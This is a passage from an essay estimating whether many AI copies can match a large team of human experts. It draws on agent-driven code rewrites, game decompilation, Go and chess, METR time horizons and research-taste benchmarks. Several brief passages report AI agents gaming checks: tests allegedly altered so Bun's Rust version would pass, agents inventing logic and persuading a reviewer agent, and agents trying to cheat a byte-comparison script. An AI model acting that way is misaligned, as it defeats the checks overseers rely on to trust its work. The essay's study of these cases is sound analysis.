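One model can also know many fields. There are 161,700 ways to choose three fields out of a hundred, so a team of 10,000 can't have a member for every combination. Team members from different fields would have to discover that they need each other, while a single copy may already know all three. An evaluator could test how much this helps by setting problems that need several distant fields and comparing one copy with a mixed team of experts.

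### How 64 agents rewrote Bun

In 2026 AI agents took days to complete some software projects that would have taken people years. One was rewriting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in the programming language Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the original, written in the language Zig, repeatedly crashed and leaked memory. Rust prevents many such errors automatically. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of its model Claude Fable 5.

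Gergely Orosz's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* (2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to rewrite Bun in Rust. Sumner spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate patterns in the Zig code, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide of about 600 lines. After a trial on three files, Sumner set agents to work on all 1,448. Within two minutes they were undoing each other's work, so he banned the commands responsible and divided 64 agents into four groups. They translated 535,496 lines in about two days, fixed some 16,000 compiler errors in about 12 hours, and spent roughly five more days getting the program to pass its tests. The whole project took 11 days and would have cost an outside customer about $165,000.

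Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which is three expert-years or 6,000 hours of work. The agents finished in 11 days, about 33 times sooner. Running day and night, the 64 agents could have worked at most about 17,000 hours in total, nearly three times as long as the engineers. Their numbers and long hours could therefore account for the whole gain, even if each agent worked no faster than a person.

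In principle, 64 engineers could also have split the 6,000 hours and finished in 12 working days. But Sumner's estimate assumes engineers who already know the code, and a company can't suddenly find 64 of them. Newcomers would have spent much of the time learning and asking questions, as Brooks warned. The agents, however, could all start with the same guide, which put some of Sumner's tacit knowledge into writing.

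Agents also make it practical to throw away a finished project and start over more than once, which few managers would ask a human team to do. *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes another project, in which Mike Krieger had hundreds of agents translate a program into 165,000 lines of a new language over a weekend. He ran the whole translation three times, discarding the first two results and improving the instructions between runs.

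Anthropic reports that 19 new faults appeared after Sumner adopted the Rust version of Bun, and that developers have fixed them all. According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, critics complained that some tests had been altered so that the Rust version would pass. The estimate of three engineers for a year is also Sumner's own judgement, and his employer sells the model. But even if the work needed only one engineer for a year, the agents finished it 33 times faster, so the estimate would have to be far too high to change the conclusion.

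### Rebuilding the code of old video games

Hobbyists who *decompile* a game reconstruct its source code from the finished program. In the strictest version, the new code must produce the same machine code as the original, byte for byte. Tom's Hardware's *Super Smash Bros Melee gets fully decompiled after over six years* reports that volunteers worked on the 2001 game for more than six years and finished in 2026 with some help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. PlayGround.ru's *Исходный код Resident Evil 4 для GameCube полностью декомпилировали с помощью нейросетей* reports that one enthusiast, Aditya Singh, used AI agents to rebuild a test version of *Resident Evil 4*, with over 523,000 lines of code, in less than a week.

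Dividing six years by a week would exaggerate how much faster the agents were. Volunteers work in their spare time, the games are different, and Singh had a file that preserved the original names of the game's functions. The agents also benefited from the volunteers' earlier work. *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the creator of decomp.dev, a site that tracked these projects, thought AI companies had clearly trained their models on this kind of work. But even if a fair estimate of the human time were six months, the agents would have been about 25 times faster.

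A third project went badly at first. The developer Maurice Heumann set three agents to rebuild *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* and a fourth to review their work. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild Call of Duty* reports that the first month's code was easy to read but wrong. The agents had invented some of the logic and removed other parts. The reviewer had no objective standard, and the other agents' comments in the code persuaded it to accept their changes. Trying to rescue that code took longer than starting again would have.

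Heumann then added a script that compared each rebuilt function with the original, byte for byte. The agents tried to cheat, and he had to close the loopholes. After three months, the rebuilt code contained 99% of the game's functions, and 83% matched exactly. Legal limits affected this project much as they would have a human one. For example, a video of the game went offline after the copyright owner reported it.

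### Why a reliable check helped

A check lets agents turn many poor attempts into one good result. If each attempt at a function has a 5% chance of being right, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 60 succeeds is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

The script then identifies a correct version by comparing bytes, so it doesn't share the agents' blind spots. Without the script, a reviewer would have to find one of about three correct versions among 60, and a reviewer with the same blind spots as the agents might well choose an incorrect one. Repetition doesn't help if the model has no chance of writing the function correctly.

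Bun had a similar advantage. Its tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could check both the Zig and Rust versions. Willison (2026), on his programming blog, put the number of individual checks at a million. Anthropic calls such tests a "built-in referee" and notes that agents can work against one for days without a person judging the quality. The old program also specified exactly what the new one had to do, and most files could be translated in parallel. Orosz adds that the method needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well.

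Work that passes a check can still be poor in ways the check doesn't measure. The creator of decomp.dev found that, without human guidance, agents write code that produces the right bytes but is clearly unlike the original developers' work. As people used AI to raise their projects' completion percentages, he concluded that the site's public ranking did more harm than good, and closed it to new projects.

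Much of what ten thousand experts do in a decade, including choosing which problem to work on, can't be checked by a test. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. An estimator should therefore use Bun as evidence about other work that tests can check, and reduce the estimate for work that only experts can judge.

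### Differences, directions and tests

| Difference | Effect on the estimate | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Copies lack laboratories, money and legal standing | Too high for physical work | Give the AI a budget and a physical task, and count the hours people spend on it |
| Copies lack tacit skill | Too high where skill comes from hands-on practice | Compare newcomers whom the AI instructs with newcomers whom an expert instructs |
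| Experiments take a fixed time | Too high if the copies have fewer years than the team | Hide the results of past experiments and see whether a simulator predicts them |
| Nobody can predict some outcomes | Too high if the estimator assumes the team could | Check whether the field's experts forecast better than novices |
| People adopt inventions slowly | Too high if the estimate covers use as well as invention | Look up how long similar inventions took to spread |
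| Copies share blind spots | Too high for judgement and review | Compare how often two copies and two experts make the same mistake |
| Some work has no automatic check | Too high if the evidence comes from checkable work | Have experts grade the results without knowing who produced them |
| An operator can copy a trained specialist | Too low where experts are scarce | Count the people who have the skill and the years it takes to learn |
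| Copies share memory | Too low where work needs much communication | Compare groups of copies with and without shared notes |
| Copies don't resign | Slightly too low for long projects | Find the staff turnover in a reference project |
| One copy knows many fields | Too low where a solution combines distant fields | Set such problems to one copy and to a mixed team |
| Copies start and stop at will | Too low where the workload varies | Measure how long a human team spends on hiring and waiting for work |

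## Whether more people and more time can replace a better idea

Most corrections for the differences between people and copies change the estimate of how much useful work the copies do. They don't help with a problem whose solution needs an idea nobody on the team would ever have. An AI that had such an idea could succeed where the team fails, however large the team is and however long it works. Conversely, an AI that could only recombine ideas it had learned from people would fail at some problems that human teams have solved.

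### A dog's mind at high speed

Vinge asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living", run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. He clearly expected that it would not, because in his view the way a mind is built limits what it can think of, and running it faster doesn't change that limit. A fast dog would have more time to learn about its surroundings, but it would get no closer to inventing algebra, and a million fast dogs would presumably do no better. Vinge added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

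The dog analogy shows that one mind can be permanently out of another's reach, but it doesn't show that any mind surpasses people as people surpass dogs. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* offers more of an argument. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 5*, he uses the analogy with animals but also compares people who have a certain mental ability with people who lack it.

Bostrom argues that neither speed nor numbers can fully explain why animals lack complex language and long-term plans. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than human brains. Small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have highly developed language and reasoning, so these abilities do not depend on living in a large society. Some people are born unable to recognise simple tunes, though they think normally in most other respects. Bostrom infers that there may be talents no human has,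 and that a mind with one of them would find some problems easy that we find impossible.

The argument makes differences in kind believable, because fairly small changes in a brain seem to produce them. It is much weaker evidence about how many useful talents remain unrealised. The hunter-gatherers are also a weaker example than they look, since even a small band inherits a language that many earlier generations developed.

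### Ten thousand average physicists

AISafety.info claims that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. It gives no evidence for this, but the history of the theory provides some. In *LLMs can't jump*, the Google DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy (2026) recounts that Einstein began in 1907 with the thought that acceleration mimics gravity. In 1912 and 1913, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann looked for equations to express it. They found the right measure of curvature but rejected it because they wrongly concluded that it did not reproduce Newton's law where gravity is weak. The mistake delayed the theory by about two years, and by November 1915 the mathematician David Hilbert was competing with Einstein to find the equations.

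A large team would have helped with the equations. One of ten thousand physicists might well have caught the mistake within months, and Hilbert's progress shows that others could work on the problem once Einstein had made his main ideas public. It is less clear that the team would have had Einstein's idea of 1907. No observation required a new theory. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that bodies of different mass fall equally fast, and astronomers blamed the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet. Other physicists did try to develop new theories of gravity. Gunnar Nordström published a consistent one before Einstein finished his, but it predicted that gravity does not bend light, and in 1919 astronomers found that it does.

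Suppose each physicist independently has a probability p of finding the key idea in the time allowed. The chance that at least one of n physicists finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person's chance of having the idea, p, is one in 10,000, a team of 10,000 has a 63% chance that at least one member has it. If p is one in a million, the same team has a 1% chance, but a team of a million would have a 63% chance. If p is zero, as it presumably is for Vinge's dogs, no team is large enough. AISafety.info's claim fits either of the last two cases. Enough average physicists could replace Einstein only if p is above zero and the others recognised the idea when one of them had it.

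The historical record is a rough check on whether more people produce more great ideas. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four published lists to count significant advances from 1800 to 2000, and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The commenter guessed that the number of scientists rose by about the same factor, which would mean the total hardly changed. Taken literally, this gives a returns exponent of zero.

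Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easier discoveries, and that general relativity could be discovered only once. One asked whether science would progress as fast today with only as many scientists as in 1700, which seems very unlikely. Lists of great advances also have room for only so many entries, however many people are working. The count is therefore poor evidence that extra scientists add nothing, though it suggests that great discoveries have not increased as fast as the number of researchers.

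### A bound that stays true and may be far too low

If a task x needs an idea that no team member could have, x lies outside H(n, T, R) no matter how many people (n) or how much time (T) the team has, with the technology in R held fixed. The lower bound is still correct if the premises about the AI hold, but it doesn't cover x, and imagining a larger team can't extend it to x.

The bound could also be far below the truth without anyone noticing. Suppose that of 100 hard problems, the team could solve 60 in ten years, a team ten times larger could solve 65, and no human team with that technology could ever solve more than 70. An AI might solve 95. The estimates would level off near 70, and someone might mistake this for the limit of intelligence itself.

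Even if ten thousand experts could not do something in ten years, an AI might still be able to, because the comparison does not set an upper limit on what an AI can do. The most common error in using the comparison is to infer that an AI could not do something because the team could not.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, denies that any mind could understand things that people never could. In *David Deutsch*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Patel asked him why he expects AI to be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Deutsch first addressed hardware, arguing that a brain can run any program that a computer can, so its only limits are speed and memory, and people can extend both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he said, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.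 If mathematical insight needed some special part of the brain, a person born without it could be given a device that computes the signals that part sends.

The astronomer Martin Rees has speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human understanding, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The forum post *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* quotes Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if the obstacle is speed or memory, people can overcome it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If it is anything else, he argues, Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch considers equivalent to an appeal to the supernatural.

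Deutsch can also answer Vinge. He thinks humans acquired the ability to create explanations in a single jump, so he would not expect a series of levels of mind with people in the middle. In the interview, he attributes even a wolf's clever pursuit of a rabbit to a sophisticated inherited program, not creativity. Speed would not help a dog because it lacks the program for creating explanations, which people already have. Deutsch even guesses that an ape's brain could hold a human mind if someone changed it neuron by neuron, which is close to Vinge's remark about rewiring the dog.

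Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism is weak. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, but that doesn't make it supernatural. Deutsch also has to assume that people have no such limit, which is what Rees doubts. A commenter on the post pointed out that people could hardly discover such a limit in themselves, because someone who can't think a thought can at most notice that they're confused.

Commenters also disagreed about memory. One argued that a finite memory restricts which theories a person can entertain, so a quantitative limit becomes a qualitative one. Another replied that people can make more memory whenever they need it. But people can store something outside their heads without understanding it. A third commenter imagined teaching a small child to manipulate the symbols of logic. The child could carry out every step correctly without knowing what the steps were for, but could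 not work them out again after forgetting them.

### What people can do in principle and in ten years

An estimator doesn't have to settle this dispute, because Deutsch's claim is about what people could eventually understand, while the comparison is limited to a stated number of years. He acknowledges the difference, noting that people could not solve some travelling salesman problems in the age of the universe.

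The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a number of cities. With 25 cities there are about 3.1 × 10²³ possible routes. A computer that checks a billion routes per second would need almost ten million years, and ten thousand such computers would need almost a thousand. In 1962 Richard Bellman, and separately Michael Held and Richard Karp, published a method that reuses the shortest paths through smaller groups of cities. For 25 cities it takes about 25² × 2²⁵, or 21 billion, steps, which one computer running a billion steps per second finishes in about 21 seconds.

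Checking every route within ten years would take almost a million computers. Bellman, Held and Karp, who found the faster method, were people, so the example doesn't count against Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers. But a team that still had only the slow method at its deadline would have failed, and Deutsch's claim would not have helped anyone predict when someone would find the faster one.

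Deutsch's argument also relies on people keeping up with a better mind by adding the same technology to themselves, which the comparison rules out by fixing the team's technology in advance. Even if people are universal explainers, a team with fixed technology could work for ten years and still be far from the explanation it needs.

Patel asked Deutsch whether adults who can't find the expiry date on a driving licence could come to understand quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, but added that some might first have to learn a great deal about our intellectual culture as well as the subject. The principle gives little indication of how long that learning would take, so it is a poor basis for hiring people for a ten-year project.

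If Deutsch is right about the long run, comparing an AI with a team of experts becomes more informative, because the AI would differ from people only in things an estimator can measure, such as speed, memory and numbers. The AI might still reach the necessary idea before the team does, so the bound could be too low for any particular date.

### Teams at chess and Go

Games provide measurements of how well people do when they pool their thinking against a stronger player. In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played one game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. Each side had a day per move. Four young players, all rated well below Kasparov, recommended moves, and the public voted. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but the game was close for a long time, and he said he had never put so much effort into any other game.

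This shows that pooling can make weaker players much stronger than any of them would be alone. Early in the game the group adopted a surprising queen move proposed by one of its advisers, 15-year-old Irina Krush, so a vote does not always suppress an unusual idea. The result doesn't show how good the best possible team would have been. Kasparov later admitted to reading the team's public discussion, which he couldn't do in a normal game, and the voters made avoidable mistakes. In 2025 a crowd of about 143,000 did better, drawing with Magnus Carlsen in a variant of chess with a shuffled starting position. But both champions were human, so neither game shows what pooling can do against a nonhuman mind.

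AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. If 10,000 players had each independently had that chance, the probability that at least one of them proposed the move would have been 63%. Persuading the others would have been harder, because the move would have lost a simple vote. Genewein and colleagues quote Lee as saying that the move convinced him AlphaGo was creative. But two games later, Lee won with a move that AlphaGo had rated equally unlikely. Move 37 therefore shows that a program can find a good idea that people would rarely consider, but it doesn't show that people are incapable of having that idea.

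In May 2017 five leading Chinese professionals, all winners of major international titles, played as a team against a newer version of AlphaGo and lost, though they could discuss every move. This one loss doesn't show that pooling is no help against a machine, because the team would probably have lost even if discussion had helped a lot. DeepMind rated the newer version about 1,100 points above the one that had beaten Lee. On the usual rating scale, a team as strong as the older version would win about one game in 630. If discussion had made the team 300 points stronger than that, which would be a large gain, it would still have won only about one in 110. The five also had only a few hours, and no one knows how well they could have done with ten years to work.

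Professional Go before AlphaGo is a better test of long effort. For decades, professionals thought it was a mistake to invade a corner at the 3-3 point very early in the game. Soon after AlphaGo began doing this, many of them did too. More than a thousand professionals, working full time for decades, had not found an idea they could use almost as soon as they saw it.

AlphaGo is some of the best evidence that more people and more time don't reliably replace a better idea, but it doesn't show that the program thought in a way people can't. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, taught itself by playing 4.9 million games in three days. A professional who played 1,000 games a year for 50 years would play 50,000, so the program played about 98 careers' worth. A thousand such professionals would play about ten times as many games as the program, but each could share only a small part of what they learned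 with the others, while the program learned from every game. Someone who compared only the total number of games would have expected the professionals to be ahead.

### The abstraction barrier

The possible difference in kind has so far favoured AI, but it could also favour people. Genewein and colleagues describe an *abstraction barrier*, a hypothesis by co-author Alexander Lerchner. Current models learn from text in which people have already turned the world into concepts such as force and cause. They are excellent at absorbing and recombining these concepts but may be unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw observations. If so, their superhuman results come entirely from speed and memory.

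Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as much text as usual, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

A model given only the knowledge of 1680 would probably fail to derive Einstein's theory of gravity, but so would a team of people. Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687 and Einstein completed his in 1915, so that advance took the whole world 228 years. Nobody would expect ten thousand natural philosophers from 1680 to make it in ten years. A fair test would give the model and the people the same starting point and the same amount of thinking time, and would ask them for a single step, such as inventing calculus.

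Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, distinguished three levels of creativity, which help show where the barrier would matter. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds something new within existing rules, such as an unexpected move in Go. Transformative creativity produces a new way of thinking, such as quantum theory in physics or Cubism in painting. Genewein and colleagues argue that AI's achievements so far, including Move 37 and the proofs of new theorems, belong mostly to the first two levels. Most human research does too. A vaccine against a relative of a known virus, for example, needs no transformative idea, so the barrier would hardly affect an estimate for it.

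Zahavy makes a stronger claim about the third level. He divides reasoning into deduction, which derives consequences from rules, induction, which finds patterns in data, and abduction, which invents an explanation for something surprising. He thinks a language model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, and could even have found the error that delayed Einstein and Grossmann. But he calls models "structurally incapable" of coming up with those assumptions. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he thinks they can do an easier kind of abduction, choosing among known explanations as a doctor matches symptoms to a disease.

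Zahavy's main reason is that models learn by reducing errors in their predictions, and Newton's theory made almost none. A system that only tried to predict the planets would have had no reason to rethink space and time, and might have added a hidden planet, as the astronomers did. This is a good argument about a system that learns only from astronomical data, but it is less convincing about a trained model whose user asks it to find and resolve conflicts between theories. Zahavy accepts that an AI could notice that Newton's absolute time conflicts with a constant speed of light. He thinks choosing the right way to resolve the conflict takes something more, which he expects to come from models that can simulate the physical world. Present language models may be unable to make that choice, but he does not prove that no language model could.

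A small experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives his view some support. A language model with 20 billion parameters had to say which of two rival theories was the conceptual reinterpretation, with twelve trials for each of three historical cases and two invented ones. In the relativity case, Lorentz and Einstein used the same equations for moving bodies, but Lorentz kept the ether, the medium in which light was supposed to travel, while Einstein changed what "time" means. The model was right 87% of the time when it saw the real names, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when the researchers disguised them. Relativity was the only case it still identified reliably, at 100%, because its algebra is so recognisable.

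The model had apparently relied on remembering the history. But it was small by 2026 standards, and physicists might also do badly without any of the names that gave the theories meaning.

### Rediscovering general relativity

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of transformative creativity, which Genewein and colleagues quote. An AI would receive only the information that Einstein had in the early 1900s, and would pass if it came up with general relativity. In February 2026, according to Asia Business Daily, Hassabis described a version in which the AI's training data would end in 1911. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports that he thinks a new Einstein would have to produce groundbreaking conjectures, not just solve an existing one.

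Einstein published his idea about acceleration and gravity in 1907, so a model trained on data up to 1911 could learn it from that data. The model would still have to find the mathematics of curved space and connect it to gravity, but it would not have to come up with the first idea itself. A cut-off of 1906 would be a much harder test of whether AI can form new concepts.

Researchers have begun to build models that could take such tests. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text written before 1931. It is unsuitable for this test because general relativity was already in print by then. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists others with earlier cutoffs, including a 7-billion-parameter model with a cutoff of 1913 and a 3-billion-parameter model with a cutoff of 1900.

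The paper also measures how many bits each model needs to encode a byte of text, with fewer bits meaning better prediction. The 1900 model needs 40% more bits for text from after its limit than for earlier text, and the 1913 model needs 30% more. An ordinary modern model needs 42% more after its own limit, so the old-text models seem to have seen little text from after theirs. But even a few leaked pages about Einstein could spoil the test. The old-text models are also tiny compared with the best systems of 2026 and have far less text to learn from, so a failure by one of them would be weak evidence of what a larger model could do.

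If a larger model failed, the result would be ambiguous too. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article about the proposal, reports Elon Musk's objection that Einstein was an extreme exception, so an AI that passed would be a superintelligence rather than merely as capable as a person. Musk has a point, since almost every physicist alive in 1907 would have failed, and perhaps ten thousand average ones would have failed together. A model may therefore fail the test and still match the team. Passing without leaks or hints would show that the barrier is not absolute.

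### If AI cannot form new concepts

If the abstraction barrier is real and permanent, the comparison overstates what AI could do, because human teams sometimes form new concepts. For any task that needs a new concept, the first premise, that each copy matches an expert, is false no matter how many copies there are.

If AI copies could work quickly but not invent new concepts, the proxy would overstate their abilities more on some projects than on others. In a project of ten equal steps where the seventh requires a new concept, fast copies might finish the first six in a few weeks and then stop. If people supplied the concept, the copies could do the last three just as quickly. An estimator should therefore look through the reference projects for steps that required someone to invent a new way of thinking, and give separate estimates for AI working alone and AI working with a few human theorists.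 Estimates for projects like Apollo would need little correction, while those for a search for a theory that unites gravity with quantum mechanics might need a great deal.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that large groups of AIs might go far beyond human level even if the barrier held back each member. That is plausible for the many problems that can be solved by recombining known ideas. But it does not support the bound for a problem that needs a new concept, unless working in a group gives the copies an ability that none of them has alone.

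### Evidence that would separate the cases

The most practical experiment would give a thousand copies of an older model plenty of time on a set of hard problems, and give one copy of a newer model the same problems. If the older copies solved more problems as their number grew, quantity would be making up for lower quality. If they still solved none of the problems that the newer model solved in one attempt, adding copies could not easily close the gap. The problems would need answers that a program can check, so that a good idea did not go unrecognised.

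If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is below 0.1%. But if that chance were one in a million, a million copies of an AI making one independent attempt each would still have a 63% chance of at least one success. The experiment can show that it would take a very large number of attempts to make up for lower quality, but not that it is impossible.

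To find out whether AI can form new concepts, evaluators could run Hassabis's test on a dozen breakthroughs instead of one, ending the training data before the first published hint of each. If models succeeded at several, luck or a later text left in the training data by mistake would be an unlikely explanation. Evaluators should also record how many attempts and how much thinking time each success took, because human researchers may have needed thirty years for the same step.

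New science would be more persuasive than rediscovery but harder to judge. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page approach to quantum gravity that he had developed with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. At GPT-5's rate of token use on METR's software tasks, that equals 400 to 4,000 hours of expert work, or at most two expert-years. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports mixed reactions, including from a physicist who pointed to problems the AI had introduced and another critic who called the work a publicity stunt.

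Before using this case as evidence, someone would have to check the working records to see whether the central idea came from Chandrasekaran or from the model, and physicists would have to test the idea. In Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), a theoretical physicist argues that a mathematically consistent theory may describe a universe other than ours, so neither an AI nor a person can settle the question without observations. But an AI can show that it can form a new concept even if its theory is wrong about nature. Nordström's theory of gravity, for example, was a new idea even though it was wrong.

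Go professionals adopted the early corner invasion within months, which suggests that it had been within their reach all along. Bostrom's case that AI can think in a qualitatively better way than people would be much stronger if an AI produced designs that worked in every test but that the best specialists still could not explain after years of study with good teaching. Deutsch would presumably answer that the specialists needed more time.

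## How to check the comparison against what AI systems have done

The comparison depends on one copy of an AI doing the relevant work at least as well as an expert on the team. By late 2026, evaluators had measured this for several kinds of work. AI systems had also solved problems that whole research fields had worked on for decades, so an estimator can now compare what the method would have predicted with what happened.

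### Tasks that take a person three days

METR asks people with the relevant skills to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and k describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon*, h, is the task length at which it has a one-half chance of success. Task length is always measured in human time, so a model with a 27-hour horizon may finish a 27-hour task in one hour.

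In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. The premise about single experts is therefore fairly well supported for this kind of work, for jobs of up to about three working days.

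In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticized an earlier version of METR's chart, arguing that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that software engineers oversee projects lasting months or years. The formula can be used to estimate how much a higher bar would shorten the tasks. If k is 1, a value chosen only for illustration, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. Succeeding half the time is good enough when a test can identify the successes, as it could for the rebuilt video games, because the operator can try again, but it is too low for work such as a bridge design that nobody will test until cars drive over it.

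The estimates are also imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours for one model. That range spans almost four doublings, or more than a year of progress at the present pace.

METR has listed ways its tasks differ from real work, and Witkin quotes several in *Against the METR graph*. A program can score every task, few tasks penalize mistakes or limit the resources a model may use, and none involves working with other agents. Witkin concludes that the benchmark gives almost no information about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That seems too strong, since a model's ability to do a three-day programming task is evidence about programming at least. But data from inside the AI companies suggest that the differences matter a lot.

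OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without human help. In October 2026 they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and on 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore probably less than three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. The writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds larger gaps, with estimates based on METR's chart 33 times as long as the horizons on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. These ratios can't be used to correct every time horizon, because the companies' tasks and methods of estimation differ from METR's. But the gaps make it clear enough that an estimator who applies a benchmark time horizon to work full of half-explained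 requests and unfamiliar code will set the bound too high.

METR's latest report also includes tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

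### Why a time horizon does not convert into team-years

One person working for ten years puts in about 20,000 hours. That is 741 times METR's highest time horizon, or between nine and ten doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach 20,000 hours in a little under three years, around September 2029. Someone might conclude that by then one copy will be able to do a decade of an expert's work, and that ten thousand copies will match the team.

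This treats every doubling as the same step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. There could be another flat stretch, or a steep one, between 27 and 20,000 hours, but the existing tasks are too short to reveal it.

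Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. The same design with ten-year tasks would take two million hours, or 1,000 expert-years, and the results would arrive in late 2036.

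METR's time horizons don't account for team size. They are based on how long tasks take one person, so a horizon of 20,000 hours would be evidence about what one expert could do in a decade. Multiplying by ten thousand people and counting doublings up to 200 million hours would not fix this, because two projects that take the same number of hours can differ greatly in difficulty. If a project consists of 1,000 separate programs, each of which would take a person 27 hours, a model with a 27-hour horizon would get about half of them right at the first attempt. If the project is instead 1,000 steps of 27 hours each, and a mistake in any step ruins the rest, the model has less than one chance in a thousand of getting through the first ten steps, assuming failures are independent.

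Both projects amount to 27,000 hours of work, more than one person does in ten years. The second project becomes possible again if a test catches every failure and the model can retry. Each step then takes two attempts on average, so the model needs about 2,000 attempts for the whole chain. An estimator needs to know how the parts of a ten-year project depend on one another and which of them a test can check, and the time horizon doesn't include this information.

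### Choosing experiments

Most of METR's tasks have a definite goal. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the ability to decide which experiment to run next, which matters more in open-ended research. In each of eight AI research tasks, the person or model being tested designed the experiments and drew the conclusions. The same coding agent did the programming for everyone, so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

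Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Comparing a model with the best attempt is much stricter than comparing it with an average expert, and closer to what a lower bound requires. The result also weakens the objection to the expert-team comparison that fast copies would soon run out of computing power for experiments, because copies that choose experiments better need fewer of them. However, the result covers only eight tasks, and the best of 24 recruits may not be the best in the field. The experiments also ran on computers, where feedback comes quickly.

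Anthropic's TASTE, a different test with a similar name, gave a less favorable result. It consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the model has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time at its highest effort setting and 48% at a low one, which is no better than chance.

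The results could differ because the two tests used different models, but also because they used different standards. TasteVal scores choices by how the experiments turn out, while TASTE uses the researchers' opinions, and some of the proposals they disliked might have turned out better. A model could therefore be good at research but bad at predicting what researchers like. It could also be good at investigating a question but bad at recognising which questions are worth asking. The second possibility is more worrying for an estimator, because a team with ten years has to choose many of its own questions.

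### Freelance projects

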